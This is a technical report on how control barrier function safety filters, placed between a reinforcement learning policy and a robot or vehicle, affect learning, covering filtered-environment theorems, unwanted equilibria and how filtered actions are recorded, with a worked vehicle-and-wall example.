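# Why adding a control barrier function safety filter to a reinforcement learning policy can disrupt learning

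## How a barrier filter changes the actions of a learned policy

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy chooses an action, the machine and its surroundings respond, and a numerical reward scores the result. The learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. This process requires mistakes, but some mistakes are too dangerous to allow on a drone or a walking robot, so engineers often place a safety filter between the policy and the machine. The filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces an unsafe action with a nearby safe one. A popular type of filter uses a control barrier function (CBF), a tool from control theory that turns a requirement such as "stay out of the wall" into an inequality that the action must satisfy.

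A standard reinforcement learning algorithm assumes that the action the policy chose is the action that was carried out. With a barrier filter, this assumption sometimes fails, and it fails near danger, where the policy most needs to learn. In this report, the proposed action is the policy's output, the executed action is what the machine carries out, and the correction is the difference between them. The concern about barrier filters in RL is how experience with a nonzero correction affects learning.

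### What the learner works with

The usual formal model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the machine is in a state $x$ (its position and speed, say), the policy outputs an action $u$, the machine moves to a next state $x'$, and the learner receives a reward $r$. The transition dynamics give the probability of each next state, which depends only on $x$ and $u$. The learner doesn't know these dynamics and must use only records of the form $(x, u, r, x')$ to find a policy with a high expected return, where the return is the sum $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away keeps a little over a third of its weight.

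Most algorithms for continuous actions train two networks at once, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates their long-run value. The critic learns either $Q(x,u)$, the expected return from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and following the policy afterwards, or $V(x)$, the expected return from the state alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) lays out the standard updates. Training moves $Q(x,u)$ toward the target $r + \gamma Q(x',u')$, where $u'$ is the policy's action in the next state $x'$. A deterministic actor then follows the slope of $Q$ with respect to the action. A stochastic actor can instead raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage, those that did better than $V(x)$ predicted. In both cases the update credits the recorded action with the reward and the next state, so what the policy learns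 depends heavily on which action is recorded.

An on-policy algorithm, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), learns only from data that the current policy gathered. An off-policy algorithm, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from stored data that came from older policies or other sources of actions.

### The barrier condition

A CBF starts from a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it. The aim is forward invariance: every trajectory that starts in the safe set stays there. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a result by Nagumo from the 1940s, which says that a set is invariant exactly when $h$ is not decreasing anywhere on the boundary. That condition is silent about the interior, so a controller could race toward the edge and face an impossible demand on arrival. The modern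 CBF condition covers the whole set:

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h .$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The general definition allows any strictly increasing function of $h$ that passes through zero. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly far from the boundary, where $h$ is large, but only slowly close to the boundary, and not at all at $h = 0$. The function $h$ is a CBF if every state has at least one action that satisfies the inequality.

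Ames and colleagues prove that any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the condition keeps the set invariant, provided that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. They also prove a converse for compact sets, that if some controller can keep the set invariant, then $h$ is a CBF on it. Since $-\alpha h$ is positive outside the set, the condition forces $h$ to rise there, so a controller that satisfies it steers a machine back toward the set after a gust of wind pushes it out.

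The condition is also cheap to enforce. For dynamics of the form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, which cover many robots and vehicles, $\dot h$ is linear in the action. The filter can then find the closest allowed action with a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared-distance objective and linear constraints:

$$u_{\text{exec}} = \arg\min_{u}\ \tfrac12\|u-u_{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)^\top\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)\ \ge\ -\alpha h(x).$$

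*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) used quadratic programs of this kind, with both a performance objective and a barrier, for adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

With a single constraint and no limits on the action, nobody needs a numerical solver. Write the constraint as $c^\top u \ge d$, where $c = g(x)^\top\nabla h(x)$ and $d = -\alpha h(x) - \nabla h(x)^\top f(x)$. The answer is

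$$u_{\text{exec}} = u_{\text{prop}} + \frac{\max\left(0,\ d - c^\top u_{\text{prop}}\right)}{\|c\|^2}\,c .$$

If the proposed action satisfies the constraint, the second term is zero. Otherwise, the filter moves the action along $c$ to the constraint boundary. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula inside the training loop because solving an optimisation problem at every step across thousands of parallel simulations would be slow.

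The formula can fail in two ways. First, a tight barrier combined with tight actuator limits can leave no allowed action. Second, the formula divides by $\|c\|^2$, so it works only if the action directly affects the rate of change of $h$. If the policy commands acceleration and $h$ depends only on position, the action has no such effect, and the designer must differentiate $h$ again and build a higher-order version of the condition.

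### A vehicle and a wall

The simplest example of the mechanism is one-dimensional. A vehicle is at distance $q$ from a wall, and the policy chooses its velocity $v$, which is negative when the vehicle moves toward the wall. Each time step lasts 0.1, so the next distance is $q + 0.1v$. If $h = q$ and $\alpha = 2$, then $\dot h = v$ and the filter requires $v \ge -2q$.

Suppose the vehicle is at $q = 0.1$ and the policy proposes $-1.5$. Unfiltered, the vehicle would end the step at $-0.05$, on the far side of the wall. The lowest velocity the filter allows is $-0.2$, so the filter executes $-0.2$, the correction is 1.3, and the vehicle ends at 0.08. The same proposal fares differently elsewhere:

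| Distance $q$ | Lowest allowed velocity | Executed velocity for a proposal of −1.5 | Next distance, filtered | Next distance, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | −2.0 | −1.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.08 | −0.05 |

The filter leaves the action unchanged at distances of 0.75 or more, and changes it by a larger amount as the distance shrinks below that. It intervenes well before a crash is imminent. At $q = 0.4$, the unfiltered vehicle would have finished the step safely at 0.25, but the filter still slowed it because the braking rule limits the approach speed as well as the next position.

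The theory above assumes continuous time, but an RL environment moves in discrete steps. Yang and colleagues show that after $k$ steps of length $\Delta t$, $h$ is at least $(1-\alpha\Delta t)^k$ times its starting value, minus an error term that comes from the curvature of $h$. For a flat wall, $h$ has no curvature and the error term is zero, so the filtered vehicle keeps at least 80% of its distance at every step and never reaches the wall. The result requires $\alpha\Delta t$ to be at most 1. With $\alpha = 12$, the filter would allow an action of $-1.2$ at $q = 0.1$, which would take the vehicle through the wall.

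### Three ways of joining the filter to the learner

In the first arrangement, the policy trains without the filter, which is added only at deployment. Training typically takes place in a simulator, where crashes do no damage, and every recorded action is one that the machine executed. The mismatch appears at deployment. With the filter on, a policy that learned to rush toward the wall at $-1.5$ from $q = 0.75$ and brake at the last moment is still about 0.25 from the wall after five steps.

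The second arrangement puts the filter in the training loop without giving the learning algorithm any information about how it changes the actions. At $q = 0.1$, the vehicle now produces a record in which the action is $-1.5$ and the next distance is 0.08, as if driving hard at a wall moved it only 0.02 closer. These dynamics are strange but consistent, and one can treat them as an environment in its own right, the filtered environment.

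Both of these are naive composition: an unmodified learning algorithm plus a filter it has no information about.

In the third arrangement, the learner uses information from the filter. It can store the executed action in place of the proposed one, or receive a correction penalty, which is a deduction from the reward that grows with the size of the correction. The designer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy and send gradients back through it, so that the actor's update includes how the executed action responds to the proposed one. Markgraf and colleagues describe the choice as whether to safeguard the environment or the policy. Leaving the filter in the environment preserves the learning algorithm and any guarantees it has. Moving the filter into the policy requires a differentiable optimisation layer and extra computation.

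Other authors categorize these patterns differently. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists three, but in its training-time pattern the critic learns from executed actions. That learner already uses information from the filter, so it is not an example of naive composition, even without an added penalty or layer. Two experiments "with a filter during training" can therefore test different methods.

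### What "destabilise" can mean

People who say that a barrier filter destabilises RL may mean any of three problems, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The complaint closest to the mechanism just described is that training itself goes wrong. Returns never settle, the critic's estimates diverge, or the policy stops improving while it still performs poorly. Evidence for this has to come from learning curves with and without the filter over several random seeds, or from a theorem about whether the algorithm converges. How well the finished system drives is weak evidence, because a filter can indefinitely keep a badly trained policy from hitting the wall.

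Another complaint is that the filtered system, meaning the policy, filter and machine running together, may oscillate or get stuck. The best evidence comes from control theory and does not involve learning. In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) add a CBF filter to a controller that on its own brings the system to its target from any starting point. They find that the filtered system can stop at unwanted points on the boundary of the safe set, where the unfiltered motion heads into the unsafe region exactly opposite to the filter's push and the two cancel. For example, suppose a vehicle drives straight at its target with a round pillar in the way. If it is on the line through the target and the pillar's centre, the filter removes its forward motion, and it has no sideways motion to carry it around the pillar.

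Some of these points are saddles, which most trajectories pass by. Others can attract all nearby trajectories, even when the safe set is convex. Retuning $\alpha$, or choosing another $h$ for the same safe set, does not remove these points. For systems with a two-dimensional state and a bounded obstacle, Mestres and colleagues show that the number of such points is odd, so there is always at least one. They also show that filtered trajectories can in general diverge to infinity or cycle forever, although suitable tuning of the filter rules out the cycles in the two-dimensional case.

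In *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020), Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada had earlier simulated a point robot that starts far from a circular obstacle and comes to rest on its edge. Their controller chooses the action from scratch, with progress toward the target as a soft constraint and safety as a hard one. Because it is not a pure filter, the result applies to filters only by analogy. The analysis by Mestres and colleagues is more direct evidence.

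Oscillation can also arise because the filter corrects the action only once per time step. In *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024) examine states where the action has almost no immediate effect on $h$. The barrier condition hardly restricts the action there, so the filter allows nearly any action for a whole time step and may have to correct sharply at the next one. This can cause chattering, in which the filter switches rapidly between active and inactive. In their simulation, a model fitted to quadrotor data left the safe set with the filter running at a time step of one millisecond. *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024) reports a similar problem on a real quadrotor, which oscillated and left the safe set under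 a filter with one CBF but stayed inside under a filter with several.

The controllers in these analyses are fixed, so the results don't show that the filter disrupts RL training. A learned policy could have all the same problems, or it might learn to steer around the pillar if it trains with the filter on and gets no reward while stuck.

The remaining complaint is filter dependence, which means that the policy performs well or safely only while the filter is on. Researchers can test for it by running the trained policy with and without the filter and comparing both results with those of a policy that never had one. Yang and colleagues did this on a two-dimensional navigation task with randomly placed obstacles and the same vehicle dynamics as the wall example. The policy they trained with a filter and no safety reward succeeded in 98.8% of more than a thousand test environments with the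 filter on, and in 38.7% with it off. An ordinary policy, trained and tested without a filter, succeeded in 51.4%. Yet the filter-trained policy had converged faster than the ordinary one, with no safety violations during training. The 38.7% matters if the filter will be removed, as Yang and colleagues intended. They wanted a humanoid robot to walk without a filter because noisy state estimates make one hard to run on the real machine.

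## Theory of the filter as a hidden part of the environment

Because the filtered environment responds consistently, a learner can treat the filter as part of the system it is learning to control, like a speed limiter that tightens near walls. The combined system behaves awkwardly near danger, which is why some people expect barrier filters to disrupt learning. It still poses an ordinary decision problem, though, and those who disagree have theorems about its best solution.

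### The filtered environment

Write $\phi(x,u)$ for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $u$ in state $x$. If the original environment has transition probabilities $P(x'\mid x,u)$ and rewards $r(x,u)$, the filtered environment has

$$P_\phi(x'\mid x,u)=P\big(x'\mid x,\phi(x,u)\big),\qquad r_\phi(x,u)=r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big).$$

The filtered environment's transition and reward functions are the original functions evaluated at the executed action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses these definitions and describes the result as a "bubble-wrapped" environment, in which the learner can propose any action and every proposal has a safe effect.

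The result is still a Markov decision process as long as $\phi$ depends only on $x$ and $u$, as the CBF filter in the wall example does. Most convergence theorems also require the process to be stationary, meaning that its rules don't change over time, and a fixed filter preserves this property. An unmodified algorithm that trains with a fixed filter is therefore doing ordinary reinforcement learning in an environment that includes the filter, and the data it records are correct samples from that environment.

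Some researchers consider it an error when filtered actions generate the data but the policy update uses values for unfiltered actions. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) call this a mismatch in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* and train their critic on executed actions instead. Whether it is an error depends partly on what $Q(x,u)$ means. In the filtered environment, $Q(x,u)$ is the expected return from proposing $u$, which is well defined and which a critic can learn. It is wrong only if someone reads it as the return from executing $u$, for example after removing the filter.

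The environment stops being stationary for the policy when the filter learns during training. A barrier filter needs a model of the dynamics to compute its constraint, and engineers often don't have one. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) finds that most methods of this kind therefore add an estimator or a learned model, such as a Gaussian process, which predicts an unknown function and the uncertainty of its prediction. Updating that model changes the constraint, so the same proposed action in the same state can have a different outcome than before.

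Retuning the filter has the same effect. If an engineer trains the vehicle with $\alpha=2$ and then switches to $\alpha=10$, a proposed velocity of −1.5 at $q=0.1$ takes the vehicle to 0 instead of 0.08, because the new filter allows velocities down to −1.0. An off-policy algorithm that stores old data then has contradictory records for the same state and action, and its critic moves toward an average of the two values, which is wrong for the current filter. An on-policy algorithm discards the old records, but its critic keeps estimates from the old filter until new data correct them.

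A filter built on an inaccurate model may be unsafe or too cautious, but the environment stays stationary if an engineer fits the model before training and then freezes it. Kushwaha and Biron build their filter from a Koopman model, which re-expresses the state in a larger set of features whose evolution is approximately linear. They also estimate an error margin for the model and note that it can be computed before reinforcement learning begins. Freezing the model and the margin at that point would keep the filter's rules from changing during training, but would not remove the model error.

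### Sharp corrections near the boundary

In the wall example, the filter executes the larger of the proposed velocity $v$ and the limit $-\alpha q$. With a time step of $\Delta t$, the next distance is

$$q'=\max\big(q+v\,\Delta t,\ (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,q\big).$$

The first expression is ordinary motion, and the second is motion at the limit set by the barrier. For a policy that always proposes −1.5, with $\alpha=2$ and $\Delta t=0.1$, the formula is $q'=\max(q-0.15,\ 0.8q)$. While $q$ is at least 0.75, the correction is zero and the vehicle moves 0.15 per step. Below 0.75, the correction is $1.5-2q$ and the vehicle covers a fifth of the remaining distance per step, so the distance shrinks geometrically. Starting from 1.00, the vehicle passes through 0.85, 0.70, 0.56 and 0.45, and takes 14 steps to get within 0.05 of the wall.

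This pattern comes from the barrier condition, so it isn't specific to walls. Kushwaha and Biron write the condition for discrete time as $h(x_{t+1})\ge(1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$, with $\eta$ between 0 and 1. In the wall example, $\eta=\alpha\Delta t=0.2$. In continuous time, the corresponding bound decays exponentially. *HULK* (2026), a method that trains humanoid robots to move while exerting force with their whole bodies, states it as $h(t)\ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$ and, like the wall example, multiplies the time step by the barrier constant to get the gain per step.

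With $\alpha=10$, $\eta$ is 1 and the barrier condition requires only that the next distance be non-negative. The same constant proposal now gives $q'=\max(q-0.15,\ 0)$. The filter does nothing until the vehicle is less than 0.15 from the wall. It then reduces the speed just enough for the vehicle to reach the wall exactly, and holds it there after that.

| Distance $q$ | Correction, $\alpha=2$ | Next distance, $\alpha=2$ | Correction, $\alpha=10$ | Next distance, $\alpha=10$ |
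|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 1.3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 1.4 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The correction reaches 1.5 at the wall in both cases. It builds up over a distance of 0.75 with $\alpha=2$ and 0.15 with $\alpha=10$, so it rises five times as steeply with $\alpha=10$.

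These changes of regime are hard for a smooth critic to fit. The graph of $q'$ against $q$ has a kink at the switching distance, where its slope drops from 1 to 0.8 when $\alpha=2$, and from 1 to 0 when $\alpha=10$. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update that improves its estimate at $q=0.2$ also shifts its estimate at $q=0.1$. If the dynamics differ at those two distances, the shift may be in the wrong direction. The zone near the wall is also small, so it supplies little of the critic's training data. Because the critic's training target includes its own estimate for the next state, an error near the wall spreads to all the states from which the vehicle drives toward the wall.

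There are two reasons not to overstate this problem. First, a network can easily represent a kink, though it may be hard to locate from limited data. The formula for $\alpha=2$ equals $0.8q+\max(0,\ 0.2q-0.15)$, and rectified linear units, a common type of network unit, compute exactly this kind of maximum. Second, a high $\alpha$ leaves more of the environment unchanged. Averaged over all distances from 0 to 1, the correction for a proposal of −1.5 is 0.56 with $\alpha=2$ and only 0.11 with $\alpha=10$. It isn't obvious whether a mild distortion almost everywhere is harder to learn from than a severe one in a narrow strip.

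Without a filter, a vehicle that proposes −1.5 from a distance of 0.16 survives the step, but one that does so from 0.14 crashes. If a crash ends the episode, the vehicle loses all its later reward, so the value function drops suddenly where it would have only a kink with the filter. Although the filter's corrections are abrupt compared with smooth motion, they may be less abrupt than the crashes they prevent.

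### Unwanted equilibria in the filtered system

Apart from any effect on learning, a safety filter can make a system get stuck, cycle forever (a limit cycle) or diverge, even if the unfiltered controller always reaches the target. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) look for linear controllers and filter settings that avoid this behaviour.

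Their experiments use a point that moves in a plane with velocity equal to the executed action. The controller proposes $-Kx$, where $K$ is a matrix of gains and the target is the origin. The filter measures the size of a correction with an adjustable weighting, so that corrections in some directions cost more than in others. The analysis by Mestres and colleagues gives the condition for an unwanted equilibrium $x_*$ in such a system. The point must be on the boundary of the safe set and satisfy

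$$Kx_* = c\,R\,\nabla h(x_*)\quad\text{for some } c>0,$$

where $R$ is the inverse of the weighting matrix. This equation expresses the balance between the controller's push into the obstacle and the filter's push out of it. The constant $\alpha$ doesn't appear in it, which is why retuning $\alpha$ alone can't remove the equilibrium, although it may change which starting points lead there. Changing $K$ or $R$ can move the equilibrium, make it unstable or eliminate it.

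Chen and colleagues adjust $K$, $R$ and $\alpha$ together. For each update they simulate trajectories from 512 random starting points with the filter on, penalise distance from the target, and differentiate the total cost with respect to the settings. They report three cases:

- When the safe set was a disc, the initial system had two unwanted equilibria on its edge, one of which attracted nearby trajectories. After training, none was visible and all simulated trajectories reached the target.
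- With one round obstacle, the initial system had an attracting equilibrium on the obstacle's edge. After training, all simulated trajectories reached the target. One unstable equilibrium probably remained, which is the best possible result for a linear controller with a filter and an obstacle of this kind.
- With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, the initial system had three attracting equilibria and an unstable one. After training, unwanted equilibria still existed, but all were unstable and every sampled trajectory reached the target.

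These results concern the motion of the controlled system, not the convergence of training. The training by Chen and colleagues does have a convergence guarantee. If the cost and constraints are smooth enough and the steps are small, the settings get close to a point where no small permitted change gives a first-order improvement, and the unfiltered controller remains stable throughout. This guarantee doesn't support naive composition, because their algorithm uses a known model of the dynamics and computes its gradients through the filter. It also simulates new trajectories for every update, so it can retune $\alpha$ without mixing in data from an older filter.

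Bad motion could still harm learning indirectly. A policy that rests against a pillar for most of an episode collects hundreds of almost identical records and learns little about the route around it. Chen and colleagues also warn that the cost can grow without limit if the unfiltered controller loses stability during optimisation, and that an algorithm may struggle to recover. They designed their method to prevent this, but their experiments don't measure how often it would happen to a standard learner.

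### The theorem that filtering preserves the best safe policy

Oh and colleagues argue that a safety filter need not hinder learning or limit the final policy. Their argument requires an idealised filter, which is based on a set of failure states, such as all positions beyond the wall. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. An action is safe in a state if every next state it could lead to is also in $\Omega^*$. In the wall example, $\Omega^*$ contains all distances of zero or more, and a velocity is safe at distance $q$ if it is at least $-10q$.

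A perfect filter, in their terminology, has two properties:

- The executed action is always safe.
- If the proposed action is safe, the filter leaves it unchanged.

The definition allows any safe action to replace an unsafe one. The replacement could be the nearest safe action, as in a CBF filter, or a command to brake.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists and stays fixed, that every training episode starts in $\Omega^*$, that the original environment's transition and reward rules don't change, and that rewards are bounded. It also assumes some technical conditions that make the expectations well defined. Under these assumptions, Oh and colleagues prove three results. First, every trajectory during training is safe, whatever the learning algorithm does. Second, any algorithm that converges on stationary discounted decision processes with bounded rewards also converges in the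 filtered environment. Third, if a policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, then running that policy through the same filter gives a value within $\varepsilon$ of that of the best policy that never fails.

The safety result follows almost immediately from the definitions, because the system starts in $\Omega^*$ and the filter never executes an action that could take it outside that set. The convergence result holds because the filtered environment is also a stationary decision process with bounded rewards. The algorithm receives only states, proposed actions, rewards and next states, so each step of its existing convergence proof applies once $P_\phi$ and $r_\phi$ replace $P$ and $r$.

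The optimality result takes a little more work. The best achievable value in the filtered environment satisfies the Bellman equation, which says that the value of a state is the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted future value:

$$V(x)=\sup_{u}\Big\{r\big(x,\phi(x,u)\big)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\mid x,\phi(x,u)\big]\Big\}.$$

The supremum here covers all proposals, including unsafe ones. The equation for the best safe policy is similar, but has $u$ in place of $\phi(x,u)$ and takes the supremum over safe actions only. With a perfect filter the two equations are identical, because every executed action is safe and every safe proposal passes unchanged, so the filtered learner can execute exactly the safe actions. Each equation has exactly one bounded solution, because applying its right-hand side to two different value functions shrinks the largest gap between them to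 at most $\gamma$ times its original size. The best value is therefore the same in both problems.

A policy that proposes actions in the filtered environment produces the same sequence of states and rewards as a policy that directly chooses the corresponding executed actions in the original environment. The two policies therefore have equal returns, and if one is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return for its problem, so is the other.

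Oh and colleagues cite earlier reports that a policy with no information about its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions, which triggers repeated overrides and makes the machine oscillate, or chatter. The usual remedy is to give the policy explicit information about the filter. According to the theorem, a policy that trains with the filter on doesn't need this information. If chattering reduces the policy's return, it is suboptimal in the filtered environment, and an algorithm that finds the optimal policy will eliminate it. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that trains without the filter and is filtered only at deployment, such as one that has learned to brake late.

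### Why both views of the filter have the same optimum

In a related theorem, Markgraf and colleagues prove that the optimal value function is the same whether the filter is part of the environment or the last layer of the policy. The theorem applies to filters that execute the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposes, and assumes that the safe actions in each state form a convex set, so that the nearest one is unique.

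In both formulations, the policy proposes an action based on the state, the filter converts it into the executed action, and the machine moves to a next state and produces a reward. The formulations differ only in whether the filter is treated as a step before the environment or as part of it. For any given policy parameters, the next state and reward have the same probabilities in both, so the values are also equal.

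This shows that each policy has the same value in both formulations, but the optimum could still differ if one formulation allowed more policies. Markgraf and colleagues rule this out by contradiction. They suppose that a policy over executed actions does better than the best policy over proposals. Since the filter can output every safe action, some policy over proposals results in exactly the same executed actions. The simplest one proposes those safe actions directly, since the filter doesn't alter them. This policy would have the same value as the supposedly better one, which contradicts the assumption that every policy over proposals is worse.

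In their theorem, Markgraf and colleagues compare two learners that have the same filter, so the result holds even if the filter is much too restrictive, in which case both learners would have the same poor optimum. Oh and colleagues compare the filtered learner with the best safe policy of any kind, so their theorem requires a filter that blocks nothing unnecessarily. They note that earlier work, including that of Markgraf and colleagues, doesn't characterise the largest safe set and so can't establish this stronger form of optimality.

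Markgraf and colleagues also acknowledge that their theorem has limited practical implications, because algorithms rarely find an optimal policy when states and actions are continuous. Two methods with the same optimum can follow different gradients toward it, and one may get stuck where the other doesn't.

### What the theorems leave open

The optimality theorem describes the limit of training and gives no bound on how long an algorithm takes to reach it. Oh and colleagues explicitly leave the rate of convergence to future work. Their proofs are consistent with a filter that makes learning a thousand times slower, and also with one that makes it faster. In their tests on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, filtered training reached returns at least as high as unfiltered training, but this is evidence only about those tasks and does not follow from the theorem.

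The convergence result also applies only to algorithms that are already guaranteed to converge in an ordinary environment. Oh and colleagues mention Q-learning with a table of values, actor-critic learning in which the actor and the critic learn at different speeds, and soft policy iteration, the idealised procedure behind SAC. The versions of PPO and SAC that engineers use have large neural networks and approximate updates, and no general theorem guarantees that they converge even in an ordinary environment. If one of them diverges with a filter, that doesn't contradict the convergence result.

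An algorithm's guarantee applies in the filtered environment only if its conditions hold there too. These usually include sufficient exploration of states and actions, which a cautious filter can hinder. Suppose the vehicle is at $q=0.1$ and explores by proposing velocities uniformly at random between −1.5 and 1.5. Without a filter, its average velocity would be zero. With $\alpha=2$, the filter replaces every proposal below −0.2 with −0.2. This affects 43% of proposals and makes the average executed velocity about 0.28 away from the wall. The learner still proposes the full range of velocities, but the vehicle drifts away from the boundary, so the learner collects less data there. With a less cautious filter, $\alpha=10$, the average velocity is only 0.04.

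The largest gap between the theorem and a typical barrier filter is the requirement that safe actions pass unchanged. At $q=0.1$, a velocity of −0.9 is safe because it takes the vehicle to 0.01, where it can stop and remain forever. The filter with $\alpha=2$ still replaces this velocity with −0.2, so it keeps the vehicle safe but doesn't meet the theorem's requirement.

As long as an overcautious filter is fixed and keeps the system safe, the filtered environment is stationary and the theorem's arguments for safety and convergence still hold. The Bellman argument also holds, but it identifies the best policy among those that satisfy the barrier condition, which may be worse than the best safe policy. Suppose the task is to get within 0.05 of the wall as quickly as possible from a distance of 0.1. A safe policy can do this in one step. With $\alpha=2$, the fastest approach the filter permits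 takes four steps, through distances of 0.080, 0.064, 0.051 and 0.041. More training can't remove this delay, because the filter blocks faster motion whatever the policy proposes.

Raising $\alpha$ can make the filter allow every safe action. With $\alpha=10$, the lowest allowed velocity is $-10q$, which is exactly the lowest safe velocity. The filter then meets the definition of a perfect filter, so the optimality theorem holds. But this setting also has the steepest corrections, which give the critic the most abrupt change to learn, and it leaves no margin for error. At $q=0.1$ the filter would allow a velocity of −1.0, and if the motors overshot by 5%, the vehicle would end the step beyond the wall. A lower $\alpha$ provides smoother corrections and some protection against such errors, but it blocks some safe actions.

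Smoothing a filter in other ways has a similar drawback. To handle several obstacles at once, Chen and colleagues replace the minimum of several barrier functions with a smooth approximation that is never above it. This gives a single constraint with a simple formula and convenient gradients. But the approximation can be below the true minimum by up to $\log(M)/\beta$, where $M$ is the number of barriers and $\beta$ controls the sharpness. For five barriers and $\beta=5$, that is about 0.32 in units of $h$. The filter treats safe states within this margin as unsafe.

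Model error pushes real filters further from the ideal. Kushwaha and Biron protect against it by raising the required value of $h$ at the next step by their estimated error margin $\rho$:

$$h(x_{t+1})\ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)+\rho .$$

In the wall example with $\eta=1$ and $\rho=0.02$, this would forbid every velocity that brings the vehicle closer than 0.02 to the wall, including many safe ones. When no available action satisfies the constraint, their filter uses a slack variable, which permits a violation but penalises it in the optimisation. In simulated locomotion, they found that large margins and frequent use of slack limited the filter's effectiveness. When slack is in use, the executed action may be unsafe, and then even the safety part of the theorem no longer applies. The 2025 review also describes infeasible constraints and deadlock near the boundary as unresolved problems for barrier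 filters in reinforcement learning. *HULK* trains with an approximate filter that limits the size of its corrections, so it also lacks the ideal safety guarantee.

A perfect filter is difficult to construct for most machines. The flat wall is an unusually easy case because the vehicle can change its velocity instantly. A vehicle that controls its acceleration needs room to brake, so $\Omega^*$ has to exclude states in which it is close to the wall and moving fast. Oh and colleagues say that an exact numerical method for computing such sets doesn't scale beyond six continuous state variables, and they used learned approximations in their own experiments. Random disturbances also make a perfect filter difficult to construct, because the definition requires guaranteed safety. If gusts of wind could be arbitrarily strong, a vehicle near a wall would have no safe actions, and $\Omega^*$ could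 be empty.

The theorem concerns a policy that always runs with its filter. Such a policy can be optimal in the filtered environment and still be unsafe without the filter. With $\alpha=10$ and $q=0.1$, proposals of −1.0 and −1.5 lead to the same executed action, so they have equal value and the reward does not favor the safe one. Without the filter, −1.0 stops at the wall and −1.5 goes through it. The theorem is therefore compatible with the results of Yang and colleagues, who trained a policy with a filter and no safety reward and found that it did well with the filter on and much worse with it off.

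## Theory of learning from an action that was not executed

When the filter corrects an action, the learner has a proposed action, an executed action, and one outcome. For example, at $q=0.1$ with $\alpha=2$, the policy proposes −1.5, the filter executes −0.2, and the vehicle ends the step at $q=0.08$. A standard record holds only one action, so the engineer must choose which one to store. The theorems about the filtered environment assume the record holds the proposed action. Storing the executed action can also work, but other parts of the algorithm then have to change.

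### What each record teaches the critic

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) describes four ways to record a filtered step. The reward and next state always come from the executed action. The first and simplest method pairs them with the proposed action. The second does the same but subtracts a correction penalty from the reward. The third pairs them with the executed action. The fourth keeps two records when the proposed action is unsafe, one of the proposed action with a penalty and one of the executed action without a penalty. A programmer can accidentally create a fifth version, the executed action with a penalty, by subtracting the penalty before choosing which action to store.

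| Record | What the critic estimates | Consistent actor update |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Return from proposing $u$ with the filter on | The ordinary one |
| Proposed action, with penalty | The same return minus all expected penalties | The ordinary one |
| Executed action | Return from executing $u$ and continuing with the filter on, if the target filters the next action | One that passes the policy's action through the filter (off-policy only) |
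| Executed action, with penalty | A mixture that depends on which proposals led to $u$ | None in general |
| Both | The same as for the proposed action with penalty | The ordinary one (off-policy only) |

In the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, eight general-purpose methods use projection, which executes the safe action nearest to the one the policy proposed. Four store the proposed action with a penalty, and three store it without one. Only the 2019 method of Cheng and colleagues, which also uses the filter's past corrections, stores the executed action.

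A simplified version of the wall example illustrates these entries with numbers. The reward is $-v$, where $v$ is the executed velocity, so driving toward the wall is rewarded. The discount factor is 0.9. The vehicle returns to $q=0.1$ after every step, an artificial assumption that makes each value easy to calculate. A policy that always proposes −1.5 executes −0.2 and receives a reward of 0.2 at every step, so its true value is $0.2/(1-0.9)=2$.

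If the record stores the proposed action, the critic's target is $0.2+0.9\,Q(-1.5)$, which gives the correct value, $Q(-1.5)=2$. The learner doesn't need to filter the next action in the target, because the records already contain the outcome of proposing −1.5. This is ordinary learning in the filtered environment, and the ordinary actor update is consistent with it.

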